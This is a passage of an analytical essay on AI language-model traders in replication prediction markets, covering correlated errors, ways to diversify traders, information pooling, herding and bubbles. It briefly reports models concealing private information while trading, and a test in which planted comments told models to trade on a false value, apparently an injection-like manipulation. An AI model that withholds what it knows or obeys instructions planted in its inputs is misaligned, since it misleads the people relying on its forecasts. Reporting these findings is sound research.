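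Combining different models can still help. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took weighted averages of two models' forecasts on ForecastBench. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Some of these successes may be luck, since each group had about 70 pairs. Adding more models did not consistently help.

Simple combinations of models can do worse than the best single model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well models predicted the performance of business ventures. Combining the top three models or all 20 gave less accurate rankings than the best model alone. But a sponsor can't tell which model is best until enough outcomes are known, so a combination may still be the safer choice.

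The highest published error correlation comes from stock trading. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

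Part of this correlation is mechanical, because models that always recommend buying will be right and wrong together regardless of the information they have. The calculation also covers only 177 cases and excludes recommendations to hold, which would be mild disagreement. A similar pattern could appear in a replication market if every model gave nearly every published finding a probability above 0.5.

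No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly AI forecasters' errors correlate when they predict replication outcomes. The Center for Open Science could calculate this correlation from the forecasts that teams submitted to its challenge.

### What homogenised prices look like

Similar traders can push a price far beyond what their accuracy justifies. Suppose ten copies of a model each have $100 and all give the charity claim a probability of 0.95. The market opens at 0.50 with *b* = 100, and the copies follow Begin and colleagues' staking rule. The first copy spends $45 and moves the price to 0.68. The price is 0.80 after three copies trade and 0.90 after all ten.

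If such claims hold only 70% of the time, a price of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as always forecasting 0.50. A price of 0.70 would have an expected score of 0.21. The high price reflects one opinion counted ten times, but an observer might read it as the verdict of ten traders who examined the claim separately.

Heavy trading is equally uninformative. Forty copies trading for three rounds can make 120 trades on a question, more than the 108 trades per claim in Holzmeister and colleagues' human market. Yet Begin and colleagues' forty-copy markets were not clearly more accurate than their five-copy markets. A sponsor can increase the number of trades by starting more copies, so trades per claim is not a reasonable sign of attention in these markets, though it may be in a human market.

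A homogenised market may also have nobody with enough money to correct a shared error. Suppose one more trader, also with $100, finds a large failed replication and puts the probability of the charity claim at 0.30. She would have to spend about $110 to move the price from 0.90 to 0.30. If she bets a cautious quarter of the Kelly amount, she spends about $17 and lowers the price only to 0.76. The copies still estimate 0.95, so they buy again at the lower price. Begin and colleagues note that the cost of overturning a confident consensus deters manipulators, but it also deters honest traders with better information.

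Slow settlement delays any shift of money to more accurate traders. Copies of a model that make the same errors also gain and lose together, so settlement cannot show which of them should have more influence. A model's errors could be even harder to correct if the model also wrote the claim.

Human traders could add to the problem by consulting the same models. Zhang cites a stock market study which found that orders for hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. This is consistent with investors relying on the same AI advice but doesn't prove that they did.

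### Clear answers or similar traders

Agreement among traders can be a good sign. Ten traders might all put a claim at 0.95 because the original study was very large and three other teams have replicated it. But the price would be the same if they agreed because they had all learned to trust a famous finding from the same textbooks.

These explanations are hard to separate even when the answers are known. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two tests that Kim and colleagues used. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will appear to have correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

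However, Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a misconception, this method classifies the question as hard and detects no unusual similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem alike, but the similarity appeared once they added other companies' models. They could not determine which explanation was right.

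In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. For each pair, 100 people had also given labels, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Difficulty explained only about 7% of this gap, or 14% with a finer measure. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

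Kohli estimates that groups of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on the same kinds of task. This suggests that the models share errors for reasons other than the difficulty of the tasks. But these tasks define the correct answer as the majority human opinion, which probably makes people look better than they would on replications.

How a sponsor can improve the market depends on why the AI traders agree. If the published evidence on a claim would mislead anyone, different traders will not help, and the sponsor needs new data. If only similar models misread the evidence, a different kind of trader could correct the price. Human forecasts or the p-value rule could serve as an outside check on the models. For example, a claim to which ten models assign a probability of 0.95 deserves more suspicion if its original p-value was 0.04 than if it was 0.0001.

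Once enough contracts have settled, the sponsor can check whether the claims with near-unanimous forecasts of 0.95 held about 95% of the time. Before then, it can run a partial check based on a method from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. The sponsor could likewise ask each trader for the probability that a study will replicate and, in a separate prompt, the probability that it will fail. Answers of 0.8 and 0.5 reveal a mistake because they sum to more than 1. The check would miss any error that the traders make consistently, since answers of 0.8 and 0.2 sum to 1 even if both are wrong.

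### If every model is very accurate

A supporter of AI markets might reply that correlation hardly matters if the models are rarely wrong. If two traders each have an error rate of *e* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the probability that both are wrong as

$$e^2 + r\,e(1-e).$$

| Each trader's error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Wrong when the two agree |
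|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.70 | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The reply is largely right about the number of shared errors. With a correlation of 0.70, cutting each trader's error rate from 30% to 5% reduces shared errors from 23.7% to 3.6%. Keeping the 30% error rate but making the traders' errors fully independent would reduce shared errors only to 9.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern with 15 open models. When they judged claims from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13% to 9%. The drop was entirely due to better accuracy, as the errors remained just as correlated.

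The Tulu 3 checkpoints provide another test, because preference optimisation raised both accuracy and correlation. Zhang uses a standard statistical model of correlated voters to predict how often the majority of a very large group of copies would be right. For the larger Tulu model before preference optimisation, the prediction is about 71%. A single copy was right 78.1% of the time afterwards, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence. For the smaller model, the two effects roughly cancelled out, because the prediction for the large group is about 66% and a single later copy was right 66.7% of the time.

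However, high accuracy does not make agreement more informative. If two traders each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, they are wrong 0.3% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.70, that rises to 3.7%, only slightly better than relying on one of them. Kohli found a similar shortfall on an easier task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The nine models' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model and an expected 99.5% if their errors had been independent.

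AI forecasters are also far below 95% accuracy on research claims. Median accuracy in the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge was 63%, and even a forecaster who read the evidence perfectly could not predict the role of chance in each replication. The rows for a 30% error rate are therefore closer to current conditions. If a model became accurate enough for correlation not to matter, a sponsor could publish its forecasts directly, because a market among copies of it would cost more and add almost no information.

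## Ways to make AI traders less alike

Begin and colleagues tested four small model families and found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different families. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* treats each trader's error as the sum of three independent parts. Under that assumption, 40% of the error variance in these tests is common to all the models, 28% is common to one family, and 32% belongs to the individual trader. Adding copies averages out only the 32%, and adding families also reduces the 28%. To reduce the other 40%, a sponsor needs traders with different information or better models.

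### Temperature and roles

The easiest remedy is to change the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation between copies of Llama fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%.

Lowering the correlation between forecasters can make their average forecast worse. Suppose ten copies of a model share an error with a variance of 0.7, and each adds its own random error with a variance of 0.3. The correlation is 0.70, the effective number of forecasters is 1.4, and the average's error has a variance of 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73. If a higher temperature raises the variance of the random error to 1.0, the correlation falls to 0.41 and the effective number rises to 2.1, but the variance of the average's error rises to 0.80.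 The effective number is the error variance of one copy divided by that of the average, so it can rise just because each copy gets worse.

Begin and colleagues also tried two remedies in markets of ten Llama copies, and measured the correlation between different model families separately.

| Traders | Error correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
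| Copies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Copies with different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |
| Different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 | not reported |

Roles such as sceptic, Bayesian and domain expert lowered the correlation about as much as mixed temperatures did, without the 4.4-point loss of accuracy. But the accuracy figures have margins of error of 3.5 to 5.9 points, so both the loss from mixed temperatures and the apparent gain from roles could be due to chance.

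Assigning roles to a model doesn't give it new knowledge. Whether it assesses the charity claim as a sceptic or as a domain expert, it sees the same p-value and draws on the same training data. If the sceptic always forecasts 0.10 below the model's usual answer and an enthusiast always forecasts 0.10 above it, their average is the usual answer. Roles probably help most when they make the model consider something it would otherwise skip, such as how often similar studies fail.

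### Mixing model families

Suppose a large number of traders are split equally among *k* families. Two traders picked at random come from the same family with probability 1/*k*, so the average correlation is

$$\frac{0.68 + (k-1)\,0.40}{k} = 0.40 + \frac{0.28}{k}.$$

The effective number is about 1.5 for one family, 1.9 for two, 2.1 for four and 2.3 for ten. It can never exceed 2.5.

Begin and colleagues report that a mix of just two model families, Llama and Qwen, counts as about 2.3 independent forecasters. For ten traders, that figure implies an average correlation of 0.37 across all pairs, including copies of the same model. But the correlation was 0.59 between copies of Llama and 0.61 between copies of Qwen, so five of each would count as about 1.9 independent forecasters. The paper may have applied the correlation between the two families to every pair.

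Tests of other models give similar limits. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found pairwise correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65, which would cap the effective number of models at between 1.5 and 2.6. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, seven models traded in 64 invented scenarios. Averaging any number of them could remove only about half the variance of a single model's error, which limits the effective number to about two.

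In the same experiment, more capable models had more similar errors, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence is thin, because the seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs and the weakest may have made largely random errors. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and found that both provider and accuracy mattered. Either way, a sponsor can't assume that two leading models from different companies will make different mistakes.

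Mixing model families also gives little protection against misleading evidence that every trader sees. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market where traders received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. Every order moved the price towards fair value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68% did for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model traded in a separate market, but since the comments misled all three, a mixture would probably have done badly too. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so some of the wrong orders may have come from models following those instructions. In a research-claim market, the equivalent might be a widely cited review that endorses a false finding.

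Different models can also become more alike as they trade. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) put six models in a simulated asset market where the price depended on the average of their forecasts. Only two of the six produced price bubbles when all the traders used the same model, but bubbles formed in about half of the 50 mixed runs, partly because other models started to follow the trend. The error common to all six still made up 41% of their average squared error. That market rewarded models for predicting each other, whereas a replication contract eventually pays according to the replication's result, so models trading one should have less reason to imitate each other.

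### Different training

A developer could also train models to be different. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, using small models that shared the early part of training and then continued separately. The researchers measured how much a pair's combined predictions improved on those of its average member. Pairs that shared the first half of training lost about 63% of the benefit that fully separate pairs had, and pairs that shared the first 90% lost an estimated 82%.

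Fine-tuning copies of a finished model is much cheaper, but seems to create even less diversity. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the benefit was a quarter to half as large as when all the weights continued training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding models for disagreeing. The models disagreed more, but each became less accurate, which largely cancelled the gain.

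These models predicted text, and after they separated they still learned from the same data in a different order. Fine-tuning on different data might make models differ more. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best team of five forecasts and chose two from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points less, though Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own. Excluding the fine-tuned model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

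These differences are uncertain because the researchers picked the best of 101 possible teams using the same 113 questions on which they scored it. The fine-tuned model was also built on a different base model from the others, so its contribution may not come from fine-tuning. Dividing the few hundred known replication outcomes among several models would leave each with very little training data.

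### Different evidence

Giving traders different evidence can reduce errors that even different model families share. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, model a forecaster whose error comes partly from public evidence, which everyone reads, and partly from private evidence. If a share *s* of the evidence is public and both kinds are equally noisy, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

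$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}.$$

This gives a correlation of 0.5 when half the evidence is public and 0.1 when a quarter is. At 0.1, the effective number of traders could be up to 10, four times the ceiling for mixed model families. The real correlation would be higher, because copies of one model tend to misread documents in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 settled Polymarket questions, each with up to 20 documents. All three copies read the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities, and then revised their forecasts. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.182 for copies that read everything and also exchanged probabilities. Disagreement among the copies that read everything fell by about three-quarters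 after one exchange, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

Most of the initial disagreement among the copies with private evidence came from their different documents rather than from randomness in the model's answers. At a temperature of zero, 72% of the disagreement remained.

However, nearly all of the improvement on these questions may have come from hiding the probabilities, since copies that read everything but exchanged only arguments also scored 0.165. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents did help, with a score of 0.221 against 0.243. The benefit of hiding probabilities is another reason for traders to make a first estimate before they see the market price.

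Discussion may also work better among different models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which discussion improved accuracy in mixed groups but not among copies of one model.

Dividing up a fixed set of documents adds no information to the group, but giving agents different jobs can. For the charity claim, one agent could re-run the paper's code and find that the effect disappears when the analysis includes the participants who were excluded. Another could check the raw data and find duplicated responses, and a third could search for failed replications and find a large one in a thesis. Ten agents with different personas that read only the paper would all start from the published p-value and couldn't learn that it was wrong.

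The agents' mistakes would also have different causes. For example, code can run perfectly on faulty data, and a search can miss an unpublished failure. But many papers come without code or data, which leaves the agents with little more than the paper itself. The agents might also all tend to give too much weight to, say, clean code. There seems to be no published test of such specialised traders on replication claims.

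### Market rules that reward independence

A sponsor that lets outsiders trade can't choose their models, but it can reward traders who add something new. The LMSR already does this to some extent, because later copies of a model earn nothing once the first has moved the price. But the first copy collects the whole reward, so operators have as much reason to be fast as to be original.

Numerai, a hedge fund that combines stock forecasts from outside data scientists, uses a rule that doesn't depend on who comes first. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* describes the calculation. The fund ranks and rescales each set of forecasts *f* and the combined forecast *m*, which weights participants by the money they stake. It then removes the part of *f* that *m* can explain:

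$$u = f - \frac{\sum fm}{\sum m^2}\,m.$$

The contribution is the covariance between the remainder *u* and the outcomes. An exact copy of the combined forecast has no remainder, so it scores zero however accurate it is. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that under an earlier payment rule, a participant could earn large payouts while contributing little information. Numerai still scores participants on accuracy as well.

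In a replication market, this rule would need many settled claims. Random forecasts contribute nothing on average, but over 41 claims their correlation with the outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the independent part of a trader's forecasts had a true correlation of 0.10 with outcomes, the trader would need about 400 settled claims for its expected correlation to be two standard errors above zero. Paying traders for disagreeing would be quicker, but they could then earn money by adding random numbers to their forecasts.

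Capping the total capital behind each model family doesn't require any data on outcomes. In the earlier example, ten copies with $100 each pushed the charity claim to 0.90, and a cautious trader who had found a failed replication could lower it only to 0.76. If the ten copies had to share $100, they would push the price to 0.65, and the same trader would lower it to 0.57. But the cap would hold the price down just as much if the copies were right.

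The sponsor can enforce a cap only if it knows which model each trader uses. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosure, which would also let readers see when nine of ten traders run the same model. But operators could lie or use several models at once, and disclosure could help a manipulator who knows the dominant model's weaknesses. Models with different names may also make similar errors, so the sponsor would still have to measure those errors.

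Begin and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters. In a replication market, the estimate would be rough for years. With 41 settled claims, a measured correlation of 0.55 between two traders is consistent with a true value from about 0.29 to 0.73. A sponsor could compare the traders' outputs before claims settle. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure for this, but it was only modestly linked to shared failures, partly because models from 20 providers differed so little.

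### When diversity means worse forecasters

The most different model available may also be a bad forecaster. How bad it can be and still help depends on the correlation. Suppose one trader's avoidable error has a standard deviation of 1, a second trader's has a standard deviation of *t*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. An equal average of the two beats the first trader alone if

$$\frac{1 + t^2 + 2rt}{4} < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad t < \sqrt{r^2+3} - r.$$

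At a correlation of 0.68, the second trader can improve the average even if its typical error is up to 18% larger than the better trader's. At 0.40, its error can be up to 38% larger. Suppose the better trader has a Brier score of 0.23, of which 0.20 is unavoidable. At a correlation of 0.40, the second trader would improve the average even with a score of 0.25, which is no better than always forecasting 0.50. At 0.68, it would have to score below about 0.24.

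Results from real forecasts are less encouraging if the goal is to beat the best model. In Peng and colleagues' study, a simple average of two models did at least as well as both models in 66% of 1,121 pairs. But these pairs excluded the best model in each group, and only 6% of the averages matched or beat that model. The share rose to 28% when the researchers used past outcomes to set the weights. To do this, they had at least 500 or so answered questions in each group, more than a replication market could supply for years.

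Voting has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A sponsor should therefore test whether a new trader makes the combined forecast more accurate, rather than add it just because it disagrees with the existing traders.

### When wealth returns to one model

Trading can undo a market's initial good mix of models. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that traders who bet the full Kelly amount produce the same wealth-weighted average price as Barbu and Lay's classifiers. After each settlement, wealth shifts exactly as Bayes' rule would shift the probability that each trader is right. This protects the market from bad traders. If four families start with equal wealth, the market's total logarithmic loss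 over any number of claims exceeds the best family's by at most ln 4, or about 1.4.

The drawback is that the market can end up with only one opinion. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two traders who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.6. One always believed 0.3 and the other 0.8. With full Kelly bets, the trader who believed 0.8 won all the money and the price went to 0.8. With bets a hundredth of that size, both traders survived and the price averaged about 0.6. In *Far from the madding crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) found that prices generally don't converge to the true probability. But when several traders survive, the average price is closer to the true probability than any one trader's belief is.

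Real traders would face a different claim each time and could learn from their mistakes. But wealth may also concentrate through luck, because few claims are settled. Suppose two models have Brier scores of 0.23 and 0.24 and give forecasts 0.15 apart, on either side of 0.50. With full Kelly bets, each settlement multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by about 1.35. After 41 claims, the worse model would be richer about a third of the time. With quarter-Kelly bets, the ratio changes by a factor of only about 1.08 per claim, so a lucky run shifts much less wealth. A sponsor could also reset budgets after each round, but that would discard the market's evidence about which traders forecast well.

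Equal budgets wouldn't stop independent operators from all switching to the same model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes this as a collective action problem, since each operator wants the most capable model even if the market would benefit from variety. Paying for contribution should weaken the incentive to switch, because another copy of the leading model would earn little, while a slightly weaker model with different errors could earn more. A sponsor that runs all the traders can avoid the problem by choosing the mix of models and fixing their budgets.

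## Whether AI traders pool private information through prices

When AI traders hold different evidence, a market price can be more accurate than the average of their forecasts. This works only if each trader can infer what the others know from their trades.

### Averaging forecasts and combining facts

Suppose the charity claim will replicate if and only if the original data are sound, the analysis code is correct, and the effect also occurs outside the original city. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. Three traders each check a different condition and find that it holds. Each trader still doesn't know whether the other two hold, so each gives the claim a 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 chance of replicating. Their average forecast is also 0.25, but anyone with all three facts would know that the claim will replicate.

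If the traders take turns, the price can reach the right answer. The first trader moves it to 0.25. The second infers that the first check went well, because a bad result would have sent the price to 0, and moves the price to 0.50. The third infers that both earlier checks went well and moves it to 1. An LMSR market rewards traders for moving the price to their own estimates. If the traders ignored each other's trades, each would set the price at 0.25.

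### Four markets of increasing difficulty

Galanis ran markets like this one with language models. Three traders with £1,000 each took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. The contracts concerned a company's profits, and the signals were yes-or-no facts about its sales in three countries. Each trader's prompt listed which signals the others could see, but not the values of those signals.

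| Market | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Prices with perfect reasoning | Median price of correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | near 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | near 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

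In the first three markets, each trader saw one signal. In the very hard market, the first trader saw every signal except the first, the second saw every signal except the second, and so on. All three traders saw two Yes signals, so each put the chance of a payout at 0.50.

The third trader can still work out the answer. The first trader's price of 0.50 shows that the second and third signals are not both No, because two No signals would have made the price 0. If the third signal were No, the second trader would therefore know that the second was Yes, count exactly two Yes signals, and raise the price to 1. The price stays at 0.50, so the third signal must be Yes and the contract will pay nothing. This is a version of the well-known "dirty faces" logic puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

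The medians in the table come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models in twelve teams. A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that perfectly rational traders would find the right answer in all four kinds of market given enough rounds, so the failures come from the traders' reasoning rather than the market's rules.

The medium market hardly tests pooling, because the third trader's No settles the question by itself. In the very hard market, the median price of 0.50 equals each trader's initial belief, so the typical market pooled no information. The hard market's median of 0.73 is well above the 0.25 that one signal justifies, which suggests some pooling. But Galanis used only one set of signals for each kind of market, so traders that tended to push prices up would appear to do well in the hard market and badly in the very hard one. The weakest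 models roughly fit this pattern, with prices near 0.75 in both markets.

Many markets did much worse than the median. Traders lost £46 on average, but would have made £25 if every market had reached the right answer. Only the third trader made money on average, so a trader with private evidence might prefer to wait for others to trade first.

People also pool private information imperfectly. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information. The comparison with AI traders is rough because those people did not trade in Galanis's four markets.

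### Which changes improved the prices

Letting traders post public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though honest comments would have revealed the answer at once. The traders held information back. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with about 84 for their private notes. Longer trading did not clearly improve accuracy either. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects from allowing comments or extending trading.

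Telling traders to maximise their profit over all rounds also made no clear difference, perhaps because the models did not plan ahead. A trader loses nothing by revealing its signal on its last turn, but the first and second traders did not become more open then. The traders were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the prompt included a summary of findings from the first wave. Accuracy did not improve, and the traders concealed more. This is a weak test of learning because the summary gave general facts, such as which trading position was most profitable, but did not explain any mistakes.

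More capable teams had fewer extreme errors, but their median market was no more accurate. A wider mix of capabilities reduced errors only among the worst fifth of markets. The experiment provides little evidence on whether mixing models helps, because only four of the twelve teams were mixed and each model in those teams always traded in the same position.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with the then-frontier models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the two waves.

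| Market | Within 0.1 of the right answer, January → April | Confidently wrong | Near 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% → 81% | 6% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| Medium | 69% → 100% | 15% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Hard | 44% → 51% | 26% → 19% | 8% → 8% |
| Very hard | 19% → 17% | 30% → 10% | 38% → 66% |

The newer models did better in the three easier markets, though the gain in the hard market could be due to chance. In the very hard market, they mostly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.50. That reduced the mean squared error from about 0.44 to 0.29, which is still worse than a constant price of 0.50 would give. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and there seems to be no published test of the replacements in these markets.

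### Asking the traders what they know

A sponsor that runs all the traders could ask them to share their evidence directly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models can do this in conversation. In its 65 tasks, the agents in a group share some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each agent also has facts of its own. All the facts together point to the right answer.

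Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The groups tended to settle on the facts they all knew before anyone mentioned the missing ones. When the researchers made each agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose to 80% under a milder rule that had agents share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading answer might be wrong.

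The models could use each other's facts but often failed to mention their own. The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 agents with partial information nearly always got them wrong, so ordinary research questions should be easier. Still, for a sponsor that runs ten agents, requiring each to list its findings looks more promising than relying on them to infer one another's findings from prices. A market is more useful when independent operators have paid for evidence and would not share it for free.

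### Herding and bubbles

Traders can also ignore their own evidence and copy earlier trades. In such an information cascade, later trades add no information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on this behaviour with language models. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private signal 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for people. Cascades occurred in 0 to 9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people.

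When a model trades on private evidence, it helps pool information because later traders can learn from the trade. But a model that always follows its own signal learns nothing from other traders. Models sometimes follow outside opinion instead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. The survey notes that nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

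Bubbles are a more dramatic failure, in which traders buy because the price is rising and push it far above the asset's fair value. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices close to fair value in a laboratory market where people usually create bubbles. Later experiments gave mixed results. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each trading with copies of itself, and five produced bubbles. Prices in some of these markets came close to the limit of 1,000, although the asset was worth 60. Three other models kept prices at or very near 60.

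Better reasoning did not always prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced them with its reasoning mode on but not with it off. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a single Gemini 3 Flash trader first forecast the fair value, then switched to predicting what the copies would do. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, also found bubbles in markets where every trader was a language model. The models predicted that recent price changes would continue and traded on those predictions. Prompts designed to suppress such habits made the bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger.

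The price of a replication contract can't rise above 1, which limits any bubble. But settlement may be a year away, and a trader that plans to sell earlier might buy just because the price is rising. The sponsor could tell its traders to consider only whether the study will replicate, and Ouyang and Sui's results suggest that such instructions can work.

### When better models make prices worse

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market in which fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to fair value. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and fair value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously, so its market corrected more slowly.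 The experiment did not test whether traders pool private information through prices, because every model received an estimate of the fair value.

The paper gives a condition under which more capable models would increase risk. Suppose the part of each trader's orders that doesn't correct the price has variance σ² and correlation *r* with the same part of other traders' orders. With many traders, the variance of the average of these parts approaches *r*σ². More capable models may have a smaller σ² but a larger *r*, and the risk rises if *r*σ² increases.

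For example, if σ² falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while *r* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, each trader improves but the market gets worse, because *r*σ² rises from 0.40 to 0.48. If σ² falls to 0.5 instead, *r*σ² drops to 0.30 and the market improves too. The researchers found that *r* increased with capability, but they did not report whether *r*σ² also increased. Their evidence therefore shows how better models could make a market worse, but not that they usually would.

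The harm was clearest in the paper's test with misleading comments, where markets made up entirely of language models had an average pricing error five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

### When every trader has read the same paper

Traders in a research-claim market would know less about each other's evidence than Galanis's traders did. An AI trader that sees a replication contract priced at 0.70 can't tell whether earlier traders re-ran the code, found another replication, or only read the same abstract.

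How far the price should move depends on whether the traders have independent evidence or the same evidence. Suppose three traders start from 0.50 and each finds evidence that would justify 0.70 by itself. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, which raises them to (7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If all three traders have read the same p-value, the right price is still 0.70.

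Both mistakes make the price a less accurate forecast. If the traders treat one shared p-value as three separate findings, the price goes to 0.93 and its expected Brier score is 0.26, worse than always forecasting 0.50. If they treat three independent findings as one, the price stays at 0.70 and the expected score is 0.12, when it could have been 0.07.

Most AI traders would probably have read the same paper and found the same related studies, so they would have little private information to pool. Averaging their forecasts would then be reasonable, and a trader that treated every earlier trade as new evidence would make the price less accurate. Pooling is more valuable when traders have done different work, such as checking raw data or paying for access to a dataset, or when people bring unpublished knowledge.

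Research evidence may be easier to pool than Galanis's signals in one respect. A large failed replication lowers a claim's probability whatever else is true, so a single trader who knows about it can correct the price, as in the medium market. But some facts are informative only in combination. Suppose the picture of eyes works either only on people who are alone or only on people in groups, and both are equally likely. One trader knows which is true. Another knows whether the replication will test donors who are alone or donors in groups, which were also equally likely. The study will replicate only if the two match, so each trader alone gives the claim a probability of 0.50.

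At a price of 0.50, neither trader has an incentive to trade, however well they reason. Ostrovsky's theorem does not cover such contracts, and Galanis's experiment excluded them. Exchanging written findings would solve the problem immediately.

A sponsor could compare the two methods on claims whose outcomes are already known. It could divide the evidence on each claim among several AI traders, then check whether the market price or a forecast based on the traders' written findings is closer to the forecast of one model given all the evidence.

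## Markets with both human and AI traders

In a hybrid market, people and AI traders buy and sell the same contracts. People could supply some of the private information that AI traders lack. For example, a psychologist who knows of an unpublished failed replication can correct a price that AI traders set from the published record. The only published tests of hybrid markets on research claims seem to come from a group at Penn State, whose AI traders traded alongside people in 2022 and 2023. These traders were feature-based bots, not language models.

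### How the Penn State bots trade

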